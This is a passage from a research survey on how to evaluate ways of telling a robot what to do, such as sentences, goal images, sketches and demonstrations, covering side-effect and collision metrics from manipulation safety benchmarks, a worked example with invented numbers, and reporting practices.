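However, a user may do something consistently without caring about it. They may have held the mug at 25 cm because that height is comfortable for their elbow. Three demonstrations are also very few for estimating a standard deviation. Varying the scene between demonstrations would help. If the mug still passes at 25 cm after somebody has taken the laptop away, the height had nothing to do with the laptop.

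Masked IRL instead has a language model guess which object the demonstrator had in mind. The demonstrator needs to check this guess, because a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any motion. *Action-Sketcher* (2026) gave an AI model finished marks, such as boxes and arrows, and told it to explain why they were the most effective ones for the task. These explanations may help train a robot, but they aren't evidence of anyone's actual reasons.

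The most direct method is to ask the user about altered versions of their own demonstration. Software could show the same motion with the mug held by the rim, at half the speed, or 10 cm closer to the laptop, and the user would mark each version as acceptable or not. The study would then score the robot only on the features that the user didn't accept changes to. Each clip should change only one feature, so that a rejection shows which change the user disliked.

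Corrections during a rollout give similar evidence with less preparation. If a user pushes the arm up as it nears the laptop, the user probably cares about the arm's height or about the laptop. The absence of a correction is weaker evidence, because the user may not have noticed the problem in time or may not have thought it worth reaching for the arm. Researchers who count corrections should therefore also ask users after the rollout whether they wanted to correct anything but didn't.

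## Measuring unwanted contact, moved objects and broken prohibitions

A robot can finish a task and also do something the user would have objected to. *ImageInThat* reports this problem in a test of whether pictures made with its prototype could be turned into robot programs. For each task, GPT-4o, a model that reads text and images, received a sequence of pictures, data about the scene and a few ready-made commands such as "pick" and "place", and was asked to write the program ten times. The test scored the programs instead of the robot's motions, because poor grasps or camera errors would have affected the motions.

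One task was to put a bowl in the sink, put an orange in it and turn on the tap. The program did this in 8 of 10 runs, but in 6 of the 10 it also moved a second orange into a second bowl. Since only two runs failed, at least four of the successful runs moved an orange that should have stayed where it was. Between two and four runs did the task and nothing else.

In another task, stacking one donut on a plate with another, 7 of 10 programs succeeded and 3 contained code to rearrange spoons. The 70% success rate is accurate if those 3 were the failures, but if they were all among the successes, only 40% of the programs succeeded without code to rearrange spoons. The researchers explain that the model often detected nonexistent changes between pictures and confused similar objects.

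### Three kinds of side constraint

Users state some side constraints, such as "don't carry it over the laptop". They leave others unsaid because they take them for granted. For example, hardly anyone who asks for a washed orange adds that the other orange should stay where it is. They discover a few only when the robot breaks them. Someone may not realize they mind a wet bowl on a wooden table until they see the ring it leaves.

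Researchers can score a stated constraint by checking the robot's logs, for example to confirm that the mug is never above the laptop's outline. Some policies would go around the laptop without being told, so a low violation rate doesn't show that the robot used the message. Running the same scene for users who mind the mug passing over the laptop and users who don't can help measure the message's effect. If the mug crosses the laptop in 10% of rollouts for users who mind and 50% for the others, the message made a difference of 40 percentage points. If the rate is 10% for both, the message had no effect on it.

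To check constraints that users take for granted, researchers can record the position of every object nobody mentioned before and after the rollout, and log what the robot touches during it.

Users discover some constraints only by watching the robot, so researchers have to ask about these after the rollout. They should start with an open question, such as "did the robot do anything you didn't want?", because asking about the table first would suggest a complaint. Some participants should watch a rollout in which nothing went wrong, to show how often people complain anyway. It would be unfair to count a discovered constraint against a sentence or a drawing, since the user couldn't have included it.

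Each method misses some violations:

| What happens | Contact log | Before-and-after comparison | Position log | Question to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The arm pushes a spoon 3 cm | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught if noticed |
| The arm moves the spoon and puts it back | Caught | Missed | Caught | Caught if noticed |
| The mug passes over the laptop without touching it | Missed | Missed | Caught | Caught if noticed |
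| The bowl leaves a wet ring | Missed, since the bowl was meant to touch the table | Caught only if photographs show the surface | Missed | Caught |

Contacts are easiest to log in simulation, but the logs can include false contacts. Simulators usually calculate collisions with simplified shapes, which can touch when the visible objects don't. *VLPSA* (2026), a safety filter for robot arms, scans all the simulator's contacts and separates those between visible surfaces from artefacts of the simplified shapes. On a real robot, researchers have to detect contact with force sensors or by watching video.

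### Success with and without violations

Several safety benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 count contacts and moved objects, and they combine the counts with task success in different ways.

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks in which the robot rarely has anything to bump into. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds everyday objects to 16 of these tasks as obstacles, either near the target or in the robot's path. The resulting benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 32 scenarios with 50 rollouts each. A rollout continues after a collision, and the paper reports the success rate and the collision-free rate separately.

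With its full range of movement, the policy π0.5 completed 57.8% of the tasks and avoided collisions in 17.1% of rollouts. Even if every collision-free rollout succeeded, 40.7% of all rollouts must have succeeded despite a collision, which is at least 70% of the successes. For the same policy with the researchers' safety filter, success was 67.5% and the collision-free rate 68.9%. These two rates leave much more uncertainty. If $S$ is the success rate and $C$ the collision-free rate, the share of rollouts with both lies between

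$$\max(0,\; S + C - 1) \quad \text{and} \quad \min(S, C)$$

which here means anywhere from 36.4% to 67.5%. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) avoids the problem on the same benchmark by making the share of completed and collision-free rollouts its main measure.

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter, ending the rollout and counting it as a failure after any violation. This suits a user for whom one broken glass ruins the whole job, but it hides whether the robot would have finished and what else it would have hit, so the paper also reports a collision rate. In its hardest test with human hands holding objects in the robot's way, π0.5 succeeded 51.3% of the time and collided 10.0% of the time, so most failures involved no collision. The robots often stopped, wavered until time ran out or picked up the wrong object without touching anything else. Picking up the wrong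 object is a failure to convey intent that a collision count can't detect.

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead adds up the violations in each rollout to get a cost. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, sends a mobile robot through simulated homes to find and fetch objects. On the search task, a policy trained only for success had a success rate of 82.2% and an average cost of 12.4, while a policy trained with safety penalties had a success rate of 86.5% and an average cost of 1.9.

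The total depends on how the researchers count each event. Colliding in a tight corner adds 1 at every time step, while damage to a group of fragile objects adds 1 only once. A robot that bumps a wall for 20 steps gets a total 20 times higher than one that knocks over a vase, though few users would consider it 20 times worse. Counting only whether a violation occurred ignores repetition. *SafeManip* (2026) reports that in its tests on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, cases with any collision averaged between 3.1 and 4.5 collisions.

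*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored ordinary rollouts on LIBERO and on the same kitchen tasks, with no added obstacles. Its eight types of violation include using too much force, tilting a carried object by more than 15°, and moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm. On LIBERO, 15 of the 18 policies tested succeeded more than 90% of the time, but 18% to 28% of those policies' rollouts contained a violation. In the kitchens, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful rollouts contained one.

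The table gives their results for five kitchen policies. The third column subtracts the second from the first.

| Policy | Success | Success with a violation | Success without a violation | No violation, successful or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 32.4% | 12.3% | 20.1% | 44.1% |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 19.8% | 22.5% | 51.2% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 26.3% | 20.9% | 40.7% |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 24.0% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
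| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 37.7% | 44.2% | 50.1% |

GR00T-N1.5 beats π0 by 15 points on success but by less than one point when only clean successes count. The ranking changes again in the last column, where Xiaomi-Robotics-1 is sixth of the nine policies despite having the most clean successes. A robot that never moves would score 100% in that column, so the score is a poor measure on its own.

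*MANIGUARD* (2026) deals with this by also reporting how often the robot touches a relevant object at all, and how often it stays safe when it does. It sorts every rollout into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. These four counts are more useful for comparing goal formats than any single rate, because readers can calculate the other rates from them.

### How bad a violation is, and whether it is one

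A yes-or-no count treats a light push and a hard blow alike. Fan and colleagues add a severity score. If $x_t$ is a measurement at time $t$, such as force or displacement, $\tau$ is its safe limit and $s$ is a level they consider severe, then

$$\rho = \min_t\,(\tau - x_t), \qquad d = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\max(0, -\rho)}{|s - \tau|}\right)$$

The margin $\rho$ is negative when the robot broke the limit at any time, and $d$ runs from 0 for no violation to 1 for a severe one. The limit for contact force is 200 newtons and the severe level is 400, so a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 500 scores 1. The limit for moving a spoon is 5 mm and the severe level is 10 mm, so pushing one 8 mm scores 0.6. Each rollout gets the score of its worst violation, so pushing five spoons 8 mm scores the same as pushing one that far.

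The limits come from safety standards, hardware ratings and earlier benchmarks, not from users. A 5 mm limit is reasonable for a half-finished jigsaw puzzle but too strict for a newspaper. Changing the limits moderately had little effect on the ranking of policies, but rankings don't show whether a particular household would mind what the robot did. Other researchers use different limits. *PACT* (2026) counts an unexpected fingertip touch as a violation, but counts an object the robot isn't holding as toppled only if it tilts by more than 60°. Violation rates from different benchmarks therefore can't be compared directly.

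Some tasks also require what a general rule forbids. Tilting a held bottle is usually risky, but a robot can't put a bottle in a wine rack without tilting it, so Fan and colleagues switch off the tilt rule for that task. The rule then stays off for the whole rollout, including the part where the robot shouldn't tilt the bottle. They may not have found every such conflict. When the task was to move an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful rollout by every policy contained a violation. Perhaps the limits make a violation unavoidable in that task, or perhaps no policy had learned to avoid one.

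### How the constraint reaches the robot

In these benchmarks, the experimenters decide what the robot must avoid, and the user never mentions it.

| Benchmark | How the constraint reaches the robot | What the user's instruction contains |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLIBERO | A separate model picks the likeliest obstacle, and a filter steers the robot's hand around it | The task |
| Safety-CHORES | Penalties during training | The object to find or fetch |
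| LIBERO-Safety | 19,664 collision-free training demonstrations | The task |
| SafeVLA-Bench | It doesn't, except in one training experiment | The task |

Hu and colleagues' filter relies on a vision-language model to guess the constraint. It asks the model for the single most critical obstacle, so it protects one object even when the user cares about two. It also covers only the robot's hand, so the elbow can still hit things. *VLPSA* extends protection to the whole arm, but in its simulated tests the simulator supplies the correct obstacle. The tests measure how well the robot avoids a known obstacle and leave out the step of specifying which object matters.

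Avoiding collisions can also reduce task success. On SafeLIBERO's longest tasks, the filter raised the collision-free rate from 16.5% to 59.8%, but success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the detours put the arm in positions that were rare in the policy's training data. Success rose on the other three task groups, partly because robots without the filter knocked over obstacles that then hid the target.

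LIBERO-Safety has a separate test in which a model sees a still image and a dangerous instruction and decides whether to refuse. One model refused 80% of openly malicious requests but only 20% of the subtlest ones. A model that refused everything would score 100%, so the test needs safe instructions as well. It also doesn't measure whether a model obeys the user's prohibitions.

The four benchmarks in the table all give the goal as a sentence and vary the policy, the training or the scene, so none of them compares goal formats. LIBERO-Safety comes closest, with a set of tasks that rewords the instructions but still gives them as sentences. Two of the papers tabulate related work. Fan and colleagues list eleven other safety efforts, and Cui, Zhang and colleagues list ten other benchmarks, some of which don't test safety. Neither table records the goal format, so one of the listed efforts might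 have varied it. The tables might also omit a study of sketches or goal images that happened to count collisions.

### General measures of side effects

A list of hazards covers only those its writers thought of. Researchers in AI safety have proposed more general measures that would also detect unlisted changes, such as a moved spoon.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, measure how many possibilities the robot has closed off. They compare the current state $x$ with a baseline $b$, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

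$$d(x; b) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(b; s) - R(x; s),\; 0\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible states, and $R(x; s)$ is how easily the robot can get from $x$ to $s$, with 0 for impossible and values near 1 for quick. Suppose a mug can stand on the left or right of a counter and a vase can be whole or broken, which makes four states. For simplicity, let $R$ be 1 for every reachable state. Moving the mug makes no state unreachable, because the robot can move it back, so the penalty is 0. Breaking the vase makes both states with a whole vase unreachable, so the penalty is $2/4 = 0.5$.

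The main objection is that such a measure also penalises changes the user wanted. Cracking an egg for an omelette would incur the same 0.5 penalty as breaking the vase. If the penalty has a large weight, the robot will leave the egg whole, but if the weight is small, it may break the vase to save time. The measure also gives little or no penalty for moving the user's spoon, since the robot could return it, although the user will still find it missing.

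*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) infers some of what people want from the state of a room when the robot arrives, because they have already been acting on their preferences there. Suppose a vase on the shortest route from the door to the desk has a 90% chance of surviving a year if the owner cares about it, and a 5% chance if not. Starting from even odds, finding it intact after a year raises the probability that the owner cares to $0.90/(0.90 + 0.05) \approx 95\%$. An intact vase on a high shelf is hardly evidence, because it would have survived either way.

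A similar objection applies to this approach. A robot could conclude from dirty dishes in the sink that the owner likes them there, unless the user's request to wash them outweighs that conclusion. The method also requires that the user's past choices have shaped the room. In a laboratory kitchen that researchers arranged an hour ago, the position of the vase reflects the researchers' preferences, not the participant's.

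Both papers tested their ideas in small simulated grid worlds, where a program can list the possible states, but nobody can list them all for a kitchen. A study could instead approximate the severity of a side effect by timing how long a person takes to put things back, and separately record anything that can't be put back.

The objection about wanted changes is less serious for researchers than for robots. A robot has to guess which changes the user wanted, but researchers with a reference intent can exclude those changes and count the rest. This only works for changes the reference intent covers. If a user asked the robot to "tidy the counter" and it moved a letter into a drawer, the researchers would still have to decide whether it had tidied the letter away or lost it.

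### What a goal image protects

Goal images seem well suited to protecting things the user takes for granted. A sentence about one orange doesn't mention the other orange or the spoons, but a photograph of the finished scene shows them in their original places. A policy that matched the photograph exactly would leave no lasting disturbance in view, even if the user never thought about the spoons. A goal sketch that leaves out the spoons doesn't protect them in this way, because the omission could mean either "leave them alone" or "I don't care".

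A goal photograph doesn't restrict the robot's route, so the final scene would still match if the robot knocked a spoon down and put it back. The photograph also doesn't show objects inside a cupboard or outside the frame.

Specifying every object's position in a goal image can even cause side effects. If someone moves a newspaper after the user takes the photograph, a policy that follows the picture closely might drag it back, though nobody asked for that. Sundaresan and colleagues saw a milder form of this when retries disturbed their scenes. How well a goal image protects other objects also depends on how accurately the software interprets it. In the *ImageInThat* test, the extra orange moved because the model detected a change that the pictures didn't contain.

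To test this argument, researchers could place a spoon next to the mug and a laptop on the shortest route, and recruit users who want both left alone. They would count spoon movements and laptop crossings separately for each format. If the argument is right, goal images should reduce spoon movements compared with a short sentence but leave laptop crossings about the same. In half the rollouts, researchers should also move a newspaper after the user specifies the goal and before the robot starts, to measure how often a policy with a goal image moves it back.

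## Scoring end state, means, constraints and effort in one study

Researchers can measure whether a robot reached the right end state, how it moved, what it disturbed and how long the user spent telling it what to do. They rarely measure all of these for the same users and wishes. The table shows which of the six features needed for a full comparison of goal formats are present in each of seven studies.

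| Study | One policy for every format | Newcomers gave the goals | Timed them | Scored the path | Scored side constraints | Used people's own wishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gu and colleagues, RT-Trajectory | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Sundaresan and colleagues, RT-Sketch | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| *ImageInThat* | No robot | Mostly | Yes | No | No | No |
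| Mehta and colleagues, L2D2 | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yang and colleagues, AnyUser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Zou and colleagues, RoboPrompt | Yes | Yes, six | No | Partly | No | No |

The last column is empty, and the two before it nearly so. In all seven studies, the experimenters decided what the robot should do.

"Partly" in the first column means that the researchers used much the same network design for each format but trained it separately. Zou and colleagues kept each policy fixed, but their users could mix traces, points and directions in one rollout, and the results don't compare these inputs with each other. Experienced users needed fewer interventions than first-time users, but the researchers didn't record how long either group spent on them.

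The gaps in the path and constraint columns affect what the papers can claim. Gu and colleagues show a rollout in which the sketch specified that the robot should not close its gripper when it first touched an office chair, and the robot complied. They don't report how often it did so. Sundaresan and colleagues show their sketch policy correctly moving a green can towards a red one but knocking the red one over. Their centroid error doesn't measure that accident. Their count of excessive retrying comes closest to a score for side constraints.

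Yang and colleagues have the fullest row, though their path scores come from simulated tasks and their times from a separate user study. They counted a task as strictly followed only if the robot finished it and stayed within a set distance of the sketched route, such as 25 cm to either side for mopping a floor and 5 cm for wiping a table. On sketches with at most two corners, the robot finished 74.6% of tasks and strictly followed 62.5%. With six or more corners, these fell to 46.7% and 33.5%. The share of finished tasks that also kept to the route fell from 84% to 72%, a decline that the completion rate alone does not show.

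They also removed inputs from the system one at a time. Completion fell from 60.9% to 59.4% without the user's words, and to 32.1% without the sketch. However, the simulator judged completion by whether the robot covered the area that the sketch implied, so a system without the sketch had to guess that area from a short phrase. The test shows how much this system relies on sketches, but it is weak evidence of how well a carefully written sentence could describe the route.

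### A worked example with invented numbers

Existing kinds of measurement can fill the empty columns. Suppose 24 people come to a laboratory kitchen where a mug, a kettle, a laptop and a spoon are on the counter.

1. Each participant thinks of two things they would want a robot to do with the mug.
2. They specify both wishes in four formats: a sentence, a goal image, a trajectory sketch and a demonstration. Four formats have 24 possible orders, so each participant gets a different one.
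3. After the last specification, and before any policy runs, a researcher interviews them with photographs and short clips. The interview records which end states they accept, whether they care how the robot grips the mug, and whether they mind it passing over the laptop or moving the spoon.
4. One policy that accepts all four formats attempts each specification once, from the same starting scene.
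5. Scorers who don't know the format mark the end state, one means (the grip) and two side constraints (the laptop and the spoon).

The interview comes last so that its questions can't influence the specifications. If a participant doesn't care about the grip, any grip counts as respected. The score therefore reflects what participants leave open, and this doesn't affect the comparison between formats because each participant expresses the same wishes in every format.

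Each of the 24 people contributes two wishes, so each format gets 48 rollouts. All the numbers in the next table are invented, and the first five columns count rollouts out of 48.

| Format | End state reached | Grip respected | Laptop respected | Spoon respected | All four | Specification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 34 | 40 | 41 | 39 | 26 | 12 s |
| Goal image | 40 | 30 | 27 | 46 | 18 | 60 s |
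| Trajectory sketch | 36 | 38 | 42 | 38 | 24 | 25 s |
| Demonstration | 42 | 41 | 38 | 40 | 28 | 95 s |

Demonstrations rank first on end state, followed by goal images, trajectory sketches and language. Ranking the formats by specification time reverses this order. When the robot must also respect the means and constraints, language rises from last to second and goal images fall from second to last.

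The goal image's score falls because in 22 of its 40 trials with a correct end state, the robot used the wrong grip, passed over the laptop or moved the spoon. The separate columns show that the robot moved the spoon least often with the goal image, but did worst on the grip and the laptop. If only photos of the finished counter had been scored, the goal image would have ranked above language.

If the user makes a new specification after every failure, and each try has the same chance of working, the user's time per fully correct rollout is the specification time divided by the share of rollouts that were fully correct. That is about 22 seconds for language, 50 for the trajectory sketch, 160 for the goal image and 163 for the demonstration. A demonstration takes more than 1.5 times as long to make as a goal image, but the two totals are nearly equal because more of the demonstration rollouts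 are fully correct. These figures exclude the robot's time and any cleanup after failures.

The count in the "all four" column depends on how many conditions the study includes. If a robot meets each condition 90% of the time, independently, it meets all of them in 66% of rollouts when there are four conditions and 43% when there are eight. Checking more conditions lowers the count for the same robot, so the column is only useful for comparing formats within a study, or between studies that use the same conditions.

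### Whether to combine the scores

There are two good reasons to combine the measures into a single score. Home robot designers have to choose which formats to build, so they will weigh speed against accuracy even if the researchers don't. Separate columns also allow selective reporting. In the invented table, every format comes first in at least one column: language on time, the goal image on the spoon, the trajectory sketch on the laptop, and the demonstration on the rest. Four research groups that each favoured a different format could run the same study and each report that its format won. Choosing how to calculate the score before collecting the data would prevent this.

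The obvious formula, an equal-weight average of the end state, the grip and the two constraints, hides some of the difference between formats. It gives the demonstration 83.9%, language and the trajectory sketch 80.2% each, and the goal image 74.5%. The gap between best and worst is 9 percentage points, compared with 21 in the "all four" column, because an average gives a robot credit for leaving the spoon alone even when it puts the mug in the wrong place. A robot that never moved would meet both constraints, on the laptop and the spoon, every time and score 50%.

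Weights can also decide the order. Suppose the score gives a weight $a$ to reaching the end state and $1 - a$ to respecting everything. For language and the goal image, the scores out of 48 are

$$34a + 26(1-a) = 26 + 8a \qquad \text{and} \qquad 40a + 18(1-a) = 18 + 22a$$

The goal image scores higher than language when $a$ exceeds $8/14$, or about 57%. The data don't show whether the weight should be 50% or 60%.

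Adding time makes the choice harder, because the formula must then include a weight for the user's seconds. Out of 48 rollouts, the demonstration gets two more fully right than language, but it takes 83 seconds longer each time. A user who always demonstrated would therefore spend an extra $83 \times 24 = 1{,}992$ seconds, about 33 minutes, for each additional rollout that was fully right. Someone setting out surgical instruments might accept that, but it would be absurd for a mug. The two users can work from the same table, but they weight time too differently to share a combined score.

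Setting minimum standards removes the need for the exchange rate. A study could discard any format that meets the laptop constraint in less than 80% of rollouts, then pick the fastest of the rest. In the example, language and the trajectory sketch pass, the goal image fails badly, and the demonstration fails by one rollout, with 38 successes where it needed 39. With only 48 rollouts, one failure can eliminate a format near the threshold. A minimum standard makes sense for requirements nobody would trade away, but researchers should report how close each format came to it.

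A less arbitrary way to shorten the list is to drop any format that another one matches or beats on everything the user cares about. If the end state matters by itself, no format drops out, because each slower format reaches it more often. But the "all four" column already includes the end state. For a user who counts the job as failed unless all four are respected, language is faster and more often correct than the trajectory sketch and the goal image. That leaves language and the demonstration, and the choice between them depends on how much the user values their time.

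The case against a combined score seems stronger, as long as researchers address selective reporting. They can do that by naming the "all four" count as the main result before the study begins and publishing specification time and the separate counts next to it.

*Make Code as Policy Great Again* reports its results in roughly this way, though it studies how an AI model should control a robot. For five simulated tasks, it lists the success rate, the minutes per episode and the length of the model's output in separate columns. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16% of episodes and averaged 13.8 minutes when it chose each fingertip movement. When a program written in advance ran without the model, the success rate was 24% and the average time was 7.0 minutes. When the model chose one ready-made tool at a time, it succeeded in 52% of episodes and averaged 9.4 minutes, so this method took 2.4 minutes longer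 than the program but its success rate was 28 points higher. Each rate comes from only 25 episodes, so the 8-point gap between the first two is a difference of two episodes.

### Cost, scoring and small samples

If each rollout takes five minutes including the reset, the study's 192 rollouts need 16 hours of robot time. That is fewer rollouts than the 270 Sundaresan and colleagues ran for their six ordinary skills alone, or the 64 trials for each of five policies that Gu and colleagues report. Recruiting 24 people adds to the expense. In the invented example, each person would need only 6.4 minutes to make all eight specifications, though practice and the interview would probably fill most of an hour. Researchers with less money can skip the robot at first and ask human readers to guess the wishes from the specifications, which would show whether a format is worth testing further.

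Scoring is also a concern, because four marks on each of 192 rollouts make 768 judgements. Much of this can be automatic. Photographs before and after the rollout are enough to score the spoon and most end states, and the robot's position log is enough to score the laptop. A person probably has to score the grip from one frame of video per rollout, which takes each scorer 1.6 hours at 30 seconds per frame. Yang and colleagues used trained evaluators throughout, arguing that automatic scoring can miss what a user meant by a freehand sketch. Whoever does the scoring needs written tolerances beforehand. A 25 cm band on a floor, for example, is generous if the user drew the route to keep the mop off a rug.

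Small samples are the most serious objection, and careful design only partly answers it. The demonstration beat language by only two rollouts in the "all four" column, which is effectively a tie. Even language's eight-rollout lead over the goal image is weak evidence. Both formats conveyed the same 48 wishes, so researchers can compare them using only the wishes where their results differed. Suppose there were 20 such wishes, with language succeeding on 14 and the goal image on 6. If the two formats were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 12% of the time.

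Repeats of one specification tend to succeed or fail together, so they add less information than rollouts of new specifications. Running each existing specification three times would give 144 rollouts per format, but with a correlation of 0.5 between repeats, these carry as much information as $144 / (1 + 2 \times 0.5) = 72$ independent ones. Doubling the number of participants and running each specification once would give 96 rollouts per format, which provides more information for less robot time if each person's two wishes are reasonably independent. Rerunning a few failed specifications is still useful for diagnosing them.

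The analysis should also treat the participant as the unit of analysis. *ImageInThat* compared its two interfaces on 38 pairs of tasks from only ten participants. Someone who types slowly does so on all four tasks, so the pairs aren't independent. The time difference was so large that it would very likely survive a stricter test, unlike a difference of a few rollouts.

When a decision can't wait for a larger sample, such as which format to put in next year's prototype, a study of 24 people can still rule out the worst options. In the invented table, specification times of 12 and 95 seconds are so far apart that 24 people would almost certainly be enough to establish the order. The difference between respecting the laptop in 27 rollouts and in 41 is also large. An honest report would state those two findings firmly and leave open which formats rank highest.

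### What to publish with the results

Several reporting practices in the audited papers are worth copying. *ImageInThat* reports that data corruption removed one task from each of two participants, leaving 38 pairs instead of 40. The researchers also acknowledge that their comparison favoured images. Gu and colleagues disclose how they refined their sketches, which readers might otherwise have taken for first attempts.

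*Make Code as Policy Great Again* includes failed episodes in its average times, so a method can't look fast just because its failures on hard cases are left out. The researchers finalized the robot's tools before the evaluation to separate development from testing. The paper reports that when the first round of a pouring task led them to write a better tool, they developed it on different starting scenes and reran every affected episode. A study of goal formats needs a similar rule for instructions to participants. If the researchers improve the sketching tutorial after the first ten participants struggle, those participants' results should count as pilot data.

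The error bars in Yang and colleagues' charts of simulated tasks show what the captions call "simulated standard error", the variability the researchers expected. Error bars should come from the variation between actual rollouts or participants, because readers use them to judge whether a difference is real. The charts would have been more informative without these error bars.

Published times need a note on what was timed, because studies differ. *ImageInThat* timed a whole kitchen task, Mehta and colleagues timed sets of training demonstrations, and Yang and colleagues timed a single annotated photograph. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* handles a similar mismatch by placing success rates from a public leaderboard in a separate block of its table, with a note that they follow a different protocol and have no cost data.

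The most useful thing to publish is the raw list of rollouts. For the invented study, that would be 192 rows, each with an anonymous participant number, the wish, the format and its place in the order, the four marks and the specification time. The recorded wishes and the specifications should be published too, if the participants agree. A reader who thinks a moved spoon is harmless could then drop that column and recount, and one who cares only about speed could drop the grip column. Another laboratory could run the same sentences and sketches through a newer policy without recruiting anyone, though the demonstrations might not transfer to a different robot arm.
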